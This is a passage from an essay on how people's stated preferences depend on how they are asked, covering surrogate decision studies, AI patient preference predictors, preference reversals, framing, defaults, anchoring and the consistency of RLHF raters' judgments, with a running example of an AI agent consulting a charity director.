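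Even these figures may overstate how well surrogates know the individual patient. In a study of imagined strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug over no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients said yes, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The study's kappa statistic, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.18 for this question and lower for at least one other. Shalowitz and colleagues found something similar with a crude rule based on opinion surveys. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment only if there was at least a 1% chance that they could reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates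 78.4%.

Relatives may also put their own wishes in place of the patient's. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues in which nearly 6,000 people judged what surrogates should choose for an unconscious 85-year-old. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. The participants were members of the public judging invented cases, so the study shows only how relatives might project their own wishes onto a real patient.

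The studies can't establish that patients have settled wishes which their relatives often get wrong. Nobody can check what patients want once they are incapacitated, as Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers compare the surrogate's guess with what the patient said when a researcher asked her. If the patient first thought about ventilators when she heard the question, she had no earlier wish for the surrogate to know, and a surrogate who guessed wrong failed to predict an answer the patient made up on the spot. The lower accuracy for dementia would fit this explanation, but it would also fit the simpler one that relatives know less about what the patient thinks of dementia.

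Broström similarly objects that the studies record actual preferences about hypothetical situations, whereas the standard concerns what the patient would decide under conditions that may be quite unlike a research interview. He concludes that no study of this design could show that surrogates misapply the standard. That seems right, but for the same reason no such study could show that they apply it well.

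### AI predictors of what patients want

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say in surveys. Georg Starke and colleagues built the first version to use machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used what a hospital record is likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than the participants' own partners did.

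A more ambitious proposal is the *personalized* patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own emails, posts, medical records and interviews. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend it against all the published criticisms they could find. They cite a study in which a model with access to people's interviews predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The prototype also shows users which values drive each recommendation, and such a tool may help people form their preferences as well as predict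 them.

Some critics object that a P4's output changes with irrelevant features of the prompt, such as how polite it is. Earp and colleagues accept that this is a problem, but reply that people are also prone to framing effects and that better prompting may reduce it. The reply is reasonable as engineering, but if the patient's own answers would have varied with the wording, a predictor that gives one steady answer leaves out that fact about her.

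Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma that closely matches Audi's distinction. If the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, her family can read them and see when she wrote them and whether she was joking. Training removes that context. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer in her style, but it will have filled the gap with patterns from other people, which might include that those who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Marchegiani adds that the 85% result, which she gives as 84%, came from a model that had the interviews in its prompt, so it is little evidence about how a model trained on years of scattered messages would perform.

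The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because many weak clues might together support a prediction that no single message would. Earp and colleagues also point out that a P4 could cite its evidence, such as an email in which the patient told a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. Marchegiani would rather have a system that finds the email and quotes it, since a reader can't tell from a P4's output whether the prediction reflects anything the patient wrote.

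Earp and colleagues concede that no method can show for certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. They treat this as a limit on what others can know, and argue that we should compare the available methods and use the best. They are right when the patient had made up her mind, but when she hadn't, a more accurate predictor comes closer to what she would have said in some interview without recovering a decision, because she never made one. Funer and Hempeler accordingly rank a patient's expressed wishes above any prediction, however accurate, and would put more effort into helping people write advance directives while they still can. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a P4 could draft the directive, which the person would then correct and approve before losing capacity.

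The charity's agent is better placed than any surrogate, because the director is awake and can answer. It can first search the minutes and her emails, as Marchegiani proposes for patients. If it finds that she decided last spring to see the students through, it can quote the decision and ask her whether it still stands. If it finds no such decision, it may still predict her answer correctly, but it can only offer her the prediction as a draft, and she will have to make the decision herself.

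## Preference reversals

The charity's agent could ask the director to choose between seeing the students through and opening a larger tutoring centre, to rate each plan out of ten, or to say how much of the tutoring money she would give up for the students' fees. Economic theories of choice include a version of the neutrality premise called *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ranking of options. Slovic's review *The Construction of Preference* (1995) compares this to weighing. You can find the heavier of two objects by comparing them on a pan balance or by weighing each separately on a sliding scale, and both methods will pick out the same object. But people often rank options differently when they choose between them than when they price them.

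### The casino experiment

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with laboratory experiments in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971). For *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), they took the experiment to the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where they offered patrons pairs of bets like this one:

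- H, the high-chance bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- L, the long shot: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Each chip was worth 25 cents. On average, the two bets pay the same:

H: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = (132 − 24) / 12 = 9 chips

L: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = (158 − 50) / 12 = 9 chips

Each player first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Players chose H and L about equally often, but they priced L higher about 88% of the time. Players who had chosen H priced L higher 87% of the time. A player's choice was therefore almost no help in predicting which bet that player would price higher.

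Such a pattern can cost a person money. Suppose a player prefers H to L but values L at 15 chips and H at 9. She should be willing to buy L for 15 chips, swap it for H, and sell H for 9. She then has no bet and 6 fewer chips, and could repeat the cycle. Some people kept to the pattern, and Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could take money from them in this way.

Pointing out the conflict may not trouble the person either. Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had three times chosen a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, he bid 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot, but each time bid 400, the most he could win, for the bet he kept choosing. He said "Yeah" when she asked if he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

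### What a reversal implies

Write C_H and C_L for the cash values a person puts on the two bets, ≻ for "she prefers" and ~ for "she is indifferent between". The standard preference reversal is then:

H ≻ L and C_L > C_H

Procedure invariance says that she prefers a bet to a sum of money exactly when her price for the bet is higher than that sum, and is indifferent when the two are equal. Transitivity says that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. A reversal is incompatible with holding both, as the player with prices of 9 and 15 chips shows:

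1. By procedure invariance, she is indifferent between 9 chips and H.
2. She chose H over L.
3. By procedure invariance, she is indifferent between L and 15 chips.
4. By transitivity, she prefers 9 chips to 15.

But she would rather have 15 chips than 9, because more money is better. In symbols, her preferences run in a circle: C_H ~ H ≻ L ~ C_L > C_H. Either her preferences are intransitive or procedure invariance fails, or both.

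Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) found a way to tell these apart. They added a sum of cash, X, that lay between a person's two prices, and had people choose between X and each bet. For someone who prefers H to L and whose prices satisfy C_L > X > C_H, the choices have these meanings:

| X or L? | X or H? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| L | X | Intransitive preferences |
| X | X | L overpriced |
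| L | H | H underpriced |
| X | H | L overpriced and H underpriced |

Someone who overprices the long shot, L, says that it is worth more than X but chooses X over it. Slovic reports that between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, which is the usual rate. Of these reversals, 10% were intransitive and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of L alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the choices, and doesn't imply that the choices show what people really want.

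### Scale compatibility and prominence

The usual explanation of overpricing is *scale compatibility*, the idea that a feature of an option carries more weight when it is expressed in the same units as the answer. A price is a sum of money, so somebody setting one focuses more on the prize than on the odds. She may start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards for the risk of losing, but not far enough. Slovic and colleagues tested this by replacing cash prizes with ones not stated in money, such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

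The explanation doesn't depend on risk. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but they put a higher immediate cash value on the later one 75% of the time.

Slovic and colleagues describe a *prominence effect* that pulls choices in the opposite direction. When people choose, they tend to favour the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, because this is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to justify. The researchers compared choosing with *matching*, in which people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally attractive. In one problem, a road safety programme saved more lives than its rival but at a higher cost per life. Of the people who chose between the two, 67% took the programme that saved more lives, but the matching answers of another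 group implied that only 4% would have chosen it. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites a similar result for two plans to control pollution on a beach, where 48% of 104 people chose one of the plans but the matching answers of another 170 favoured it only 12% of the time.

A study by Julie Irwin and colleagues (1993) comes closer to the director's problem because it compared a public good with something that has a familiar price. People tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference. Slovic suggests that people think of the nobler reasons for preferring clean air when they choose, whereas a computer makes them think of a price. The director might likewise choose to keep faith with the students if the agent showed her the two plans side by side, but set aside little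 for them if it asked her for a figure. Nobody has tested this on charity directors, and one who handles budgets every week may be harder to sway.

### Economists try to remove the effect

Economists had good reason to suspect the experiments. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They gave people stronger financial incentives, allowed them to say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and for winnings during the experiment, tested whether people were bargaining, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Other economists raised the stakes, and one, Robert Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of each participant. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott, but still a substantial number.

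Letting people trade the bets in an experimental market did not by itself eliminate preference reversals. They disappeared in two studies, Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994), whose markets combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One interpretation, the discovered preference hypothesis, is that practice helps people find out what they wanted all along. But someone who loses money whenever her answers conflict also has a reason to make them agree, whether or not she had a preference beforehand.

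An agent's questions rarely provide such training. The director will close this programme only once, and she won't lose money in a market if the figure she gives conflicts with her choice. Any feedback will come in the autumn, too late for her to answer again.

### Random error

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some apparent reversals may be slips. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show how much slips could explain. In their model, each person has a single underlying value for a bet but makes random errors in both choosing and pricing, which may be larger in one task than the other. Suppose everyone mildly prefers the long shot. If they price carefully but choose carelessly, 90% might price it above the safer bet, but only 60% might choose it. The safer bet then wins 40% of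 the choices but only 10% of the price comparisons, even though nobody's preference has changed.

If errors are equally likely in either direction, anyone who usually chooses the safer bet should also usually price it higher. Under O'Donoghue and colleagues' strictest assumptions, the majority of a group should also favour the same bet in both tasks. The totals from the casino pair do not clearly break this rule. About half the players chose H, and at most about 12% priced it higher. Players who all preferred L could have produced these totals, but only if their choices were almost random.

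O'Donoghue and colleagues applied such tests to 323 earlier experiments. In 72% of them, the safer option did better in choices than in valuations, as the literature would suggest. But on the strictest assumptions, they could reject stable preferences in only 20%. Many of the published totals are therefore weak evidence of anything more than error.

However, totals are also a poor way to detect instability because they don't link each person's choices to that person's prices. When O'Donoghue and colleagues used two recent datasets that do, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices were more cautious than valuations, as expected, in only about half the groups, and less cautious in the others. They note that a rejection might also mean their assumptions about error were wrong. Their results cast more doubt on the claim that choosing makes people cautious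 than on the claim that the method of asking affects the preferences people express.

Repeating the questions is a more direct way to deal with error, because random slips should largely cancel out. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, did this with 184 people at the University of Warwick. The safer bet offered an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot offered a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose four times between each bet and each of several sums of money, and Loomes and Pogrebna used these choices to work out the sum each person treated as equal to the bet. Participants also valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider, and these tasks were mixed in with the choices.

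When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the values from choices, 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the median of each person's slider values, 117 reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. The long shot's average value was £6.55 based on choices and £18.32 based on the slider. Almost half the participants, 85 people, valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, but chose the safer bet all eight times.

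This result fails even the most lenient of O'Donoghue and colleagues' tests. If errors are symmetrical, a person's chance of choosing the safer bet and her chance of valuing it higher can't lie on opposite sides of 50%. The two chances can therefore differ by at most 50 percentage points, and the same limit applies to a group's averages. Participants chose the safer bet 80% of the time, but only 14% valued it higher, a gap of 66 points. Errors in pricing a long shot may not be symmetrical, since someone unsure what a chance of £50 is worth has more room to guess too high than too low. In that case, asking for a price itself biases the answer in one direction.

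Another explanation is that preferences are stable but options are hard to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that reversals occurred with both lotteries and delayed payments, as this explanation predicts, and that changing the task eliminated them. If the explanation is right, an agent might get more consistent answers by making the options easier to compare. The director would probably find it easier to compare two complete budgets than to say what a student's degree is worth in hours of tutoring.

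### When the method changes the treatment

In medicine, such differences can change what a doctor recommends. Some doctors use decision models that take a patient's values for different states of health and calculate which treatment suits her best. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein's *Making Better Decisions* (2005) describes three common ways to measure those values. With a *rating scale*, the patient places each state between death and perfect health. With a *time trade-off*, she says how many years in a given state she would exchange for a shorter life in perfect health. With a *standard gamble*, she says how much risk she would accept for a chance of full health.

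One study they cite applied the rating scale and the time trade-off to 63 men aged 55 to 75, and fed the answers into a model that compared surgery for prostate cancer with watchful waiting. The two methods led to different recommendations for 21% to 52% of the men, depending on how severe the researchers assumed the cancer to be. Only two men ranked the states of health in the same order with both methods. In another study, 60 doctors gave their own values by rating scale and standard gamble for a model of coronary heart disease. For 60% of them, the choice between surgery and drugs depended on the method.

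Johnson and colleagues conclude that such decisions are more about inventing values than uncovering them. The studies don't quite establish that, because a patient with settled views might still answer a standard gamble and a time trade-off differently. The gamble also measures how she feels about risk, and the trade-off also measures how she feels about losing years at the end of her life. If the treatments are nearly equal for her, a small change in the values can also flip the recommendation. Still, knowing that the questions were not strictly equivalent is little comfort to the patient, because her doctor would have called either recommendation the one that fits her values.

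### No preference, a misreported one, or several

Tversky and Richard Thaler compared views of preference to three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research fits the third best. In his view, people facing complex or unfamiliar options construct their preferences while answering, using whatever method the task suggests.

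In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, 127 of the 184 participants chose the safer bet all eight times, which would be strange if they had been choosing at random. But this consistency doesn't show that they had their answers in advance, because a person who constructs her answer by the same method each time will reach the same answer each time. Participants surely wanted more money and better odds before the experiment, though they may have lacked a settled view of how much of one was worth giving up for the other.

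People may have had such a view and misreported it when they named a price, but Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say that either pricing or choosing reveals the true preference. The values they inferred from choices mostly agreed with people's direct choices between the bets, and it is hard to defend both pricing a long shot at £18 and turning it down for a bet that can't pay more than £12. But the agreement between choices shows only that people chose consistently, and they also priced consistently. People who gave a high slider value to one long shot tended to give a high value to another, with a correlation of 0.915. The slider value of a long shot had a correlation of only 0.165 with the value inferred from choices about the same bet.

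Those correlations fit best with the idea that people have several preferences, one for each kind of task. However, someone with two preferences about the same bets is hard to distinguish from someone with one habit for choosing and another for pricing. People also can't keep acting on both rankings without losing money, as would happen to the player who kept buying, swapping and selling the bets.

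The experiments don't settle which of these accounts is right, and the right one may differ between people or decisions. Which one is right matters a good deal to an agent. If the director has a preference that one form of question distorts, the agent could recover it by asking in a better form. If she has no preference, no form of question will reveal one. If she has a different preference for each form of question, the agent still has to decide which one to act on.

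### Choosing, rating and setting a budget

On all three accounts, the form of a query can affect what an agent does. If the agent asks the director to choose, she may tell it to pay the students until they finish. If it asks her for a figure, she may name a sum that covers one term. In both cases it could truthfully report that it had asked her and followed her answer. Asking for ratings may not resolve the conflict, because ratings have their own bias. Slovic describes early experiments in which the odds of winning mostly determined people's ratings and choices, while the amounts of money mostly determined the prices they gave. He also describes a later experiment that found many reversals between ratings and prices.

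The agent could ask the question in two forms and compare the answers. If the director chose to see the students through and also set aside enough money to do so, the agent would have better grounds for going ahead than either answer alone would give. If her answers conflicted, the agent could show her the conflict and let her resolve it, which she could probably do better than the agent. She might adjust her second answer to fit the first, though participants at Warwick didn't do this, even when both tasks were mixed together in one session.

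Reversals occur when each option is better in some respect and the person has to trade these off, so they don't show that a principal will say anything if asked in the right way. In the Warwick experiment, people chose the safer bet 97% of the time when the chance of winning £50 was only 15%, but 43% of the time when it was 40%, so their choices depended on how good the bets were. If one arrangement would serve both the students and the tutoring centre better than another, the director should prefer it whether she chooses, rates or sets a budget.

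The experiments also provide little evidence about decisions a principal has already made. The participants at the Four Queens had not decided beforehand how to price an 11/12 chance of 12 chips. The director can report the end date her board agreed on without weighing anything, so neither scale compatibility nor prominence would lead her to name a different one.

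## How wording, order and options change answers

If the agent asks the director for a choice rather than a price, it still has to word the question, put its contents in some order, choose which options to list, and say what it will do if she doesn't reply. Each of these decisions can change people's answers, though by very different amounts, and some of the best-known effects have shrunk since psychologists first reported them.

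### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Of these 152 students, 72% took the sure programme. A second group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% took the sure programme, although its result was the same in both versions. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this *framing effect* to the starting point each wording suggests, which leads people to see the outcomes as either gains or losses. People tend to avoid risk when they see gains and take risks when they see losses.

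The framing effect has replicated well. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) puts it at about 0.6 standard deviations, comparable to raising a success rate from 36% to 64%. One of the studies behind this estimate covered more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. In an earlier analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, the gap between the two wordings averaged 22 percentage points, less than half the 50 points found in the original study.

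A common objection is that the two versions aren't equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean "at least 200". DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults, using scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, people took the risky option 23.8% of the time when the text described gains and 47.5% when it described losses. When the text spelled out both sides of both options, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Full descriptions therefore removed more than half of the gap, whereas earlier studies, most of them much smaller, had typically found that they removed all of it.

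DeKay also tried descriptions that mentioned only the good or only the bad side of each option. The share of risky choices ranged from 11% to 82%, depending on which sides people read about. An agent that gives one consequence per option to be brief could therefore influence the director far more than it would by choosing between "saved" and "die".

Other kinds of framing are weaker. Kühberger finds no consistent difference in effectiveness between messages that stress the benefits of doing something and messages that stress the harm of not doing it. He also cites an analysis of 25 studies about food, in which positive wording improved people's attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but their intentions by only 0.05. This gives some support to defenders of asking, since it suggests that wording can change how people feel about an option without changing what they intend to do. Framing also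 matters less, or not at all, once people have tried the product. A director who has met the scholarship students, for example, may be less swayed by wording than one who has only seen their cost in the budget.

### What comes before the question

In 1948, 37% of Americans surveyed said that the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news home. The figure was 73% among respondents who were first asked whether Communist countries should let in American reporters. The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness, by which people who have just claimed a right for their own side feel that they should grant it to the other.

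Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures*, tested for this effect and a similar one about abortion among 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries. Both effects appeared outside the United States, and educated people were no less susceptible. The abortion effect appeared even in some countries where the standard explanation implied that it shouldn't. But Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no order effect among 874 members of a German online panel who answered questions about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe.

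An earlier question may sometimes improve the answer to a later one rather than distort it. The Americans who thought first about their own reporters may have given the more considered answer, because the first question reminded them of a principle they accepted. Similarly, if the agent asked the director whether the charity should keep its promises to the families it tutors, and then asked about the scholarship students, she would probably be more inclined to let those students finish. But if the agent first asked whether the charity should spend its money where it helps the most children, the question would remind her of a different principle that she also accepts.

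It also matters whether people consider two decisions together or separately. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students a pair of decisions:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most of them, 73%, chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. When another 86 students saw the combined amounts, all of them chose the better pair. The first group saw both decisions at once but apparently didn't add them up. If the agent asks about the students' fees on Monday and the tutoring budget on Tuesday, it could get answers that are each sensible but make a poor plan when combined.

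### Extra options and defaults

Adding an option that hardly anybody wants can make a similar but better option more popular. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a second, less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%. The inferior pen seems to have given people a reason to take the better one.

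This *attraction effect* often fails to appear. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mainly when they described options with numbers, and seldom when people could see or taste what they were choosing. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts to produce it and reliably succeeded in 11. An agent is likely to describe options with numbers, so it may still produce the effect. It might offer the director a choice between moving all the money to tutoring and paying the students for one more year. If it added a third option, paying the students for one more year but not covering their exam fees, she might find the second more appealing, though nothing about it had changed.

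Defaults have a stronger effect. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who were non-donors unless they said otherwise, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% who stayed donors when donating was the default and 79% who chose to donate when there was no default. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) later analyzed 58 studies and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Effects varied widely between studies, and defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

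An agent that needs an answer by Friday often sets a default, such as "Unless I hear from you, I'll end all payments on 31 August." If the director doesn't reply, the agent can't tell whether she agrees with the plan, trusts the agent's judgement, or hasn't read the message.

### Arbitrary starting numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay. The students had a chance of actually buying the products. Students with digits in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of the students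 offered more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one, so they seemed to know which wine was worth more without knowing how much either was worth.

Later studies have found a smaller effect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) re-examined the effect with common goods and found it very weak. An analysis of 53 studies by Lunzheng Li and colleagues (2021) found a moderate effect on prices overall, but a smaller one when the starting number was random. Starting numbers have a more reliable effect on guesses about facts. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues tested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and this was one of the ten that replicated consistently.

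An agent would rarely use a random number, but it might ask the director whether she would set aside £10,000 for the students and then ask for the most she would spend. She could reasonably assume the agent had a reason for choosing £10,000, so the figure would influence her more than a social security number would. Her answer would still depend on the figure even if the agent had chosen it only because it was round.

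### The reasons that come to mind first

*Query theory* proposes a mechanism that could explain several of these effects. According to the theory, people who have to value something ask themselves a series of questions about it, such as "What is good about keeping this?" and "What else could I do with the money?" They answer one at a time, and the reasons they recall first make it harder to recall reasons on the other side. The order of the internal questions therefore affects the result, and the situation affects that order. (The "queries" of query theory are questions people put to themselves, not questions from an AI.)

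Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan tested the theory in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). People who own a mug typically ask about twice as much for it as other people would give up to get one. Owners tended to think first of reasons to keep the mug, while the others thought first of reasons to prefer the money. When Johnson and colleagues had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the difference in price disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar difference among people who didn't own a mug. This is better evidence than a correlation between reasons and prices would be, although typing out their reasons may make people think in a more orderly way than they usually do.

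On this account, a default works partly by making people think first of reasons to accept it, and a loss frame partly by making them think first of the losses. The person's reasons may still all be her own. The director cares about both the students and the tutoring, and a query can change her answer by affecting which she thinks of first, without telling her anything false or giving her a new value.

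The agent could put its question to her in either of these ways:

- "Twelve students are partway through courses that our scholarships pay for. Should we pay their fees until they finish, which would take £40,000 from tutoring?"
- "We have £40,000 that could go to tutoring. Should we spend it there, if that means twelve students lose their funding partway through their courses?"

Both wordings are fair, in that they give the same facts and avoid loaded language. But the first starts with the students and presents tutoring as what the charity would give up to help them, and the second does the reverse. The agent could instead set out two complete plans side by side, and DeKay's results suggest that this would make the wording matter less. It would still have to list one plan first. It would also have to decide whether to mention the charity's promise to fund the students for three years, which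 would favour the students if included and tutoring if left out.

No wording can neutrally preserve the order of her reasons, because she wasn't weighing them before the agent asked. The wording may still make no difference if she cares far more about keeping promises than about the extra tutoring. It is most likely to change her answer when her reasons are closely balanced, which is also when the agent is least able to guess what she would say.

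### Answers from people with no view

The political scientist Philip Converse gave a more radical explanation for unstable answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers changed a great deal. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers in 1956 should have predicted those of 1958 better than those of 1960, but they predicted both about equally well. Converse concluded that fewer than a fifth of people had firm views on the question and that the rest answered more or less at random. He called such answers *non-attitudes*.

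People may answer without having a view because they want to be helpful or don't want to seem ignorant. George Bishop and colleagues reported in 1980 that about a third of the people they asked in the Cincinnati area gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. An agent's principal has similar reasons to reply. A director asked a detailed question about her own charity may feel she ought to have an answer.

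Converse's conclusion doesn't follow from instability alone. Christopher Achen (1975) argued that vague questions caused much of the instability, because a person with a steady view may answer them differently on different days. When he corrected for this kind of error, people's attitudes looked much more stable. Someone might also hold several conflicting considerations and answer according to whichever comes to mind, as query theory would predict. Her answers would vary but still reflect things she cares about. This account fits the director better than Converse's model does, since she has many views that bear on the students, even if she has none about what should happen to them.

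### Tests of consistency

Developers of language models collect this kind of answer on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters score or compare a model's replies, and developers train the model to produce the replies that raters favour. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first check whether these ratings express preferences at all. They propose four tests:

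1. Repeat the same question later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
2. Reword it without changing its meaning. Large changes suggest a preference that the rater constructed while answering.
3. Change the order of the options. Large changes suggest careless answering.
4. Compare the rater's answers to different questions about the same value. Conflicts suggest that the rater has no coherent position on it.

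For the first test, a rater's score is the share of repeated items on which the two ratings are close enough:

consistency = (repeated items where |r₁ − r₂| ≤ τ) / (all repeated items)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the earlier and later ratings, and τ is the largest difference that counts as agreement, for example 15 points on a 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI replies, and found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a reply that declined to judge whether Kanye West was a good role model. Such a reply can seem either balanced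 or evasive.

These labels depend on the researchers' judgement of the content as well as on the ratings. The researchers thought nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But PRISM's raters often saw several replies side by side, and they might reasonably rate the same greeting lower next to a warmer one. Some apparent non-attitudes may therefore be caused by the other options on the screen.

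For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They identified three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing. In 70.8% of 281 comparisons, the rater's two scores were within 15 points, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version of the same request.

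Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their answers didn't just add random noise that would cancel out. However, the 18.6% appears to add two results together. In simulated panels of five raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (about 11%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when they came only from the less consistent half. The measure of inconsistency is also indirect, because it compares the spread of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, with the spread across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who carefully distinguished mild privacy violations from serious ones could count as inconsistent.

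These people were paid raters who worked through long series of prompts that had no bearing on their own plans. The director has more reason to think before answering, because she will have to live with what happens to her charity. But a busy principal who gets many questions from an agent might come to treat them much as raters do.

### When the goal stays the same

It is usually hard to tell whether a new wording has changed what people want or only how they report it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by teaching people what to want. Their participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle gains and loses points on its way to a destination, and then compared pairs of short routes. They could judge a route by the points it earned along the way, or by how good the driver's decisions were given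 where the vehicle could still go. A learning algorithm must be built on an assumption about which standard people use, and if that assumption is wrong, the algorithm may infer the wrong goal from their answers.

Showing people the points each route had earned made their answers fit the first standard better, and showing them how far each route fell short of the best possible play made their answers fit the second better, though nobody told them to use these figures. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards the first standard, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant change. Only nine people answered each version, so these results are tentative. In a variant of the game that involved chance, "Which path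 do you prefer to start with?" shifted answers significantly, but towards a standard other than the one the researchers intended.

These questions mean different things, so a person could answer each one differently without contradicting themselves. An algorithm that treats every answer as a report of the same preference misses this difference. The director could likewise say that tutoring has the better immediate outcomes and that paying the students reflects better decision-making. An agent that asked her only one of these questions might mistake her answer for her decision on the whole matter.

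### Moral answers over two weeks

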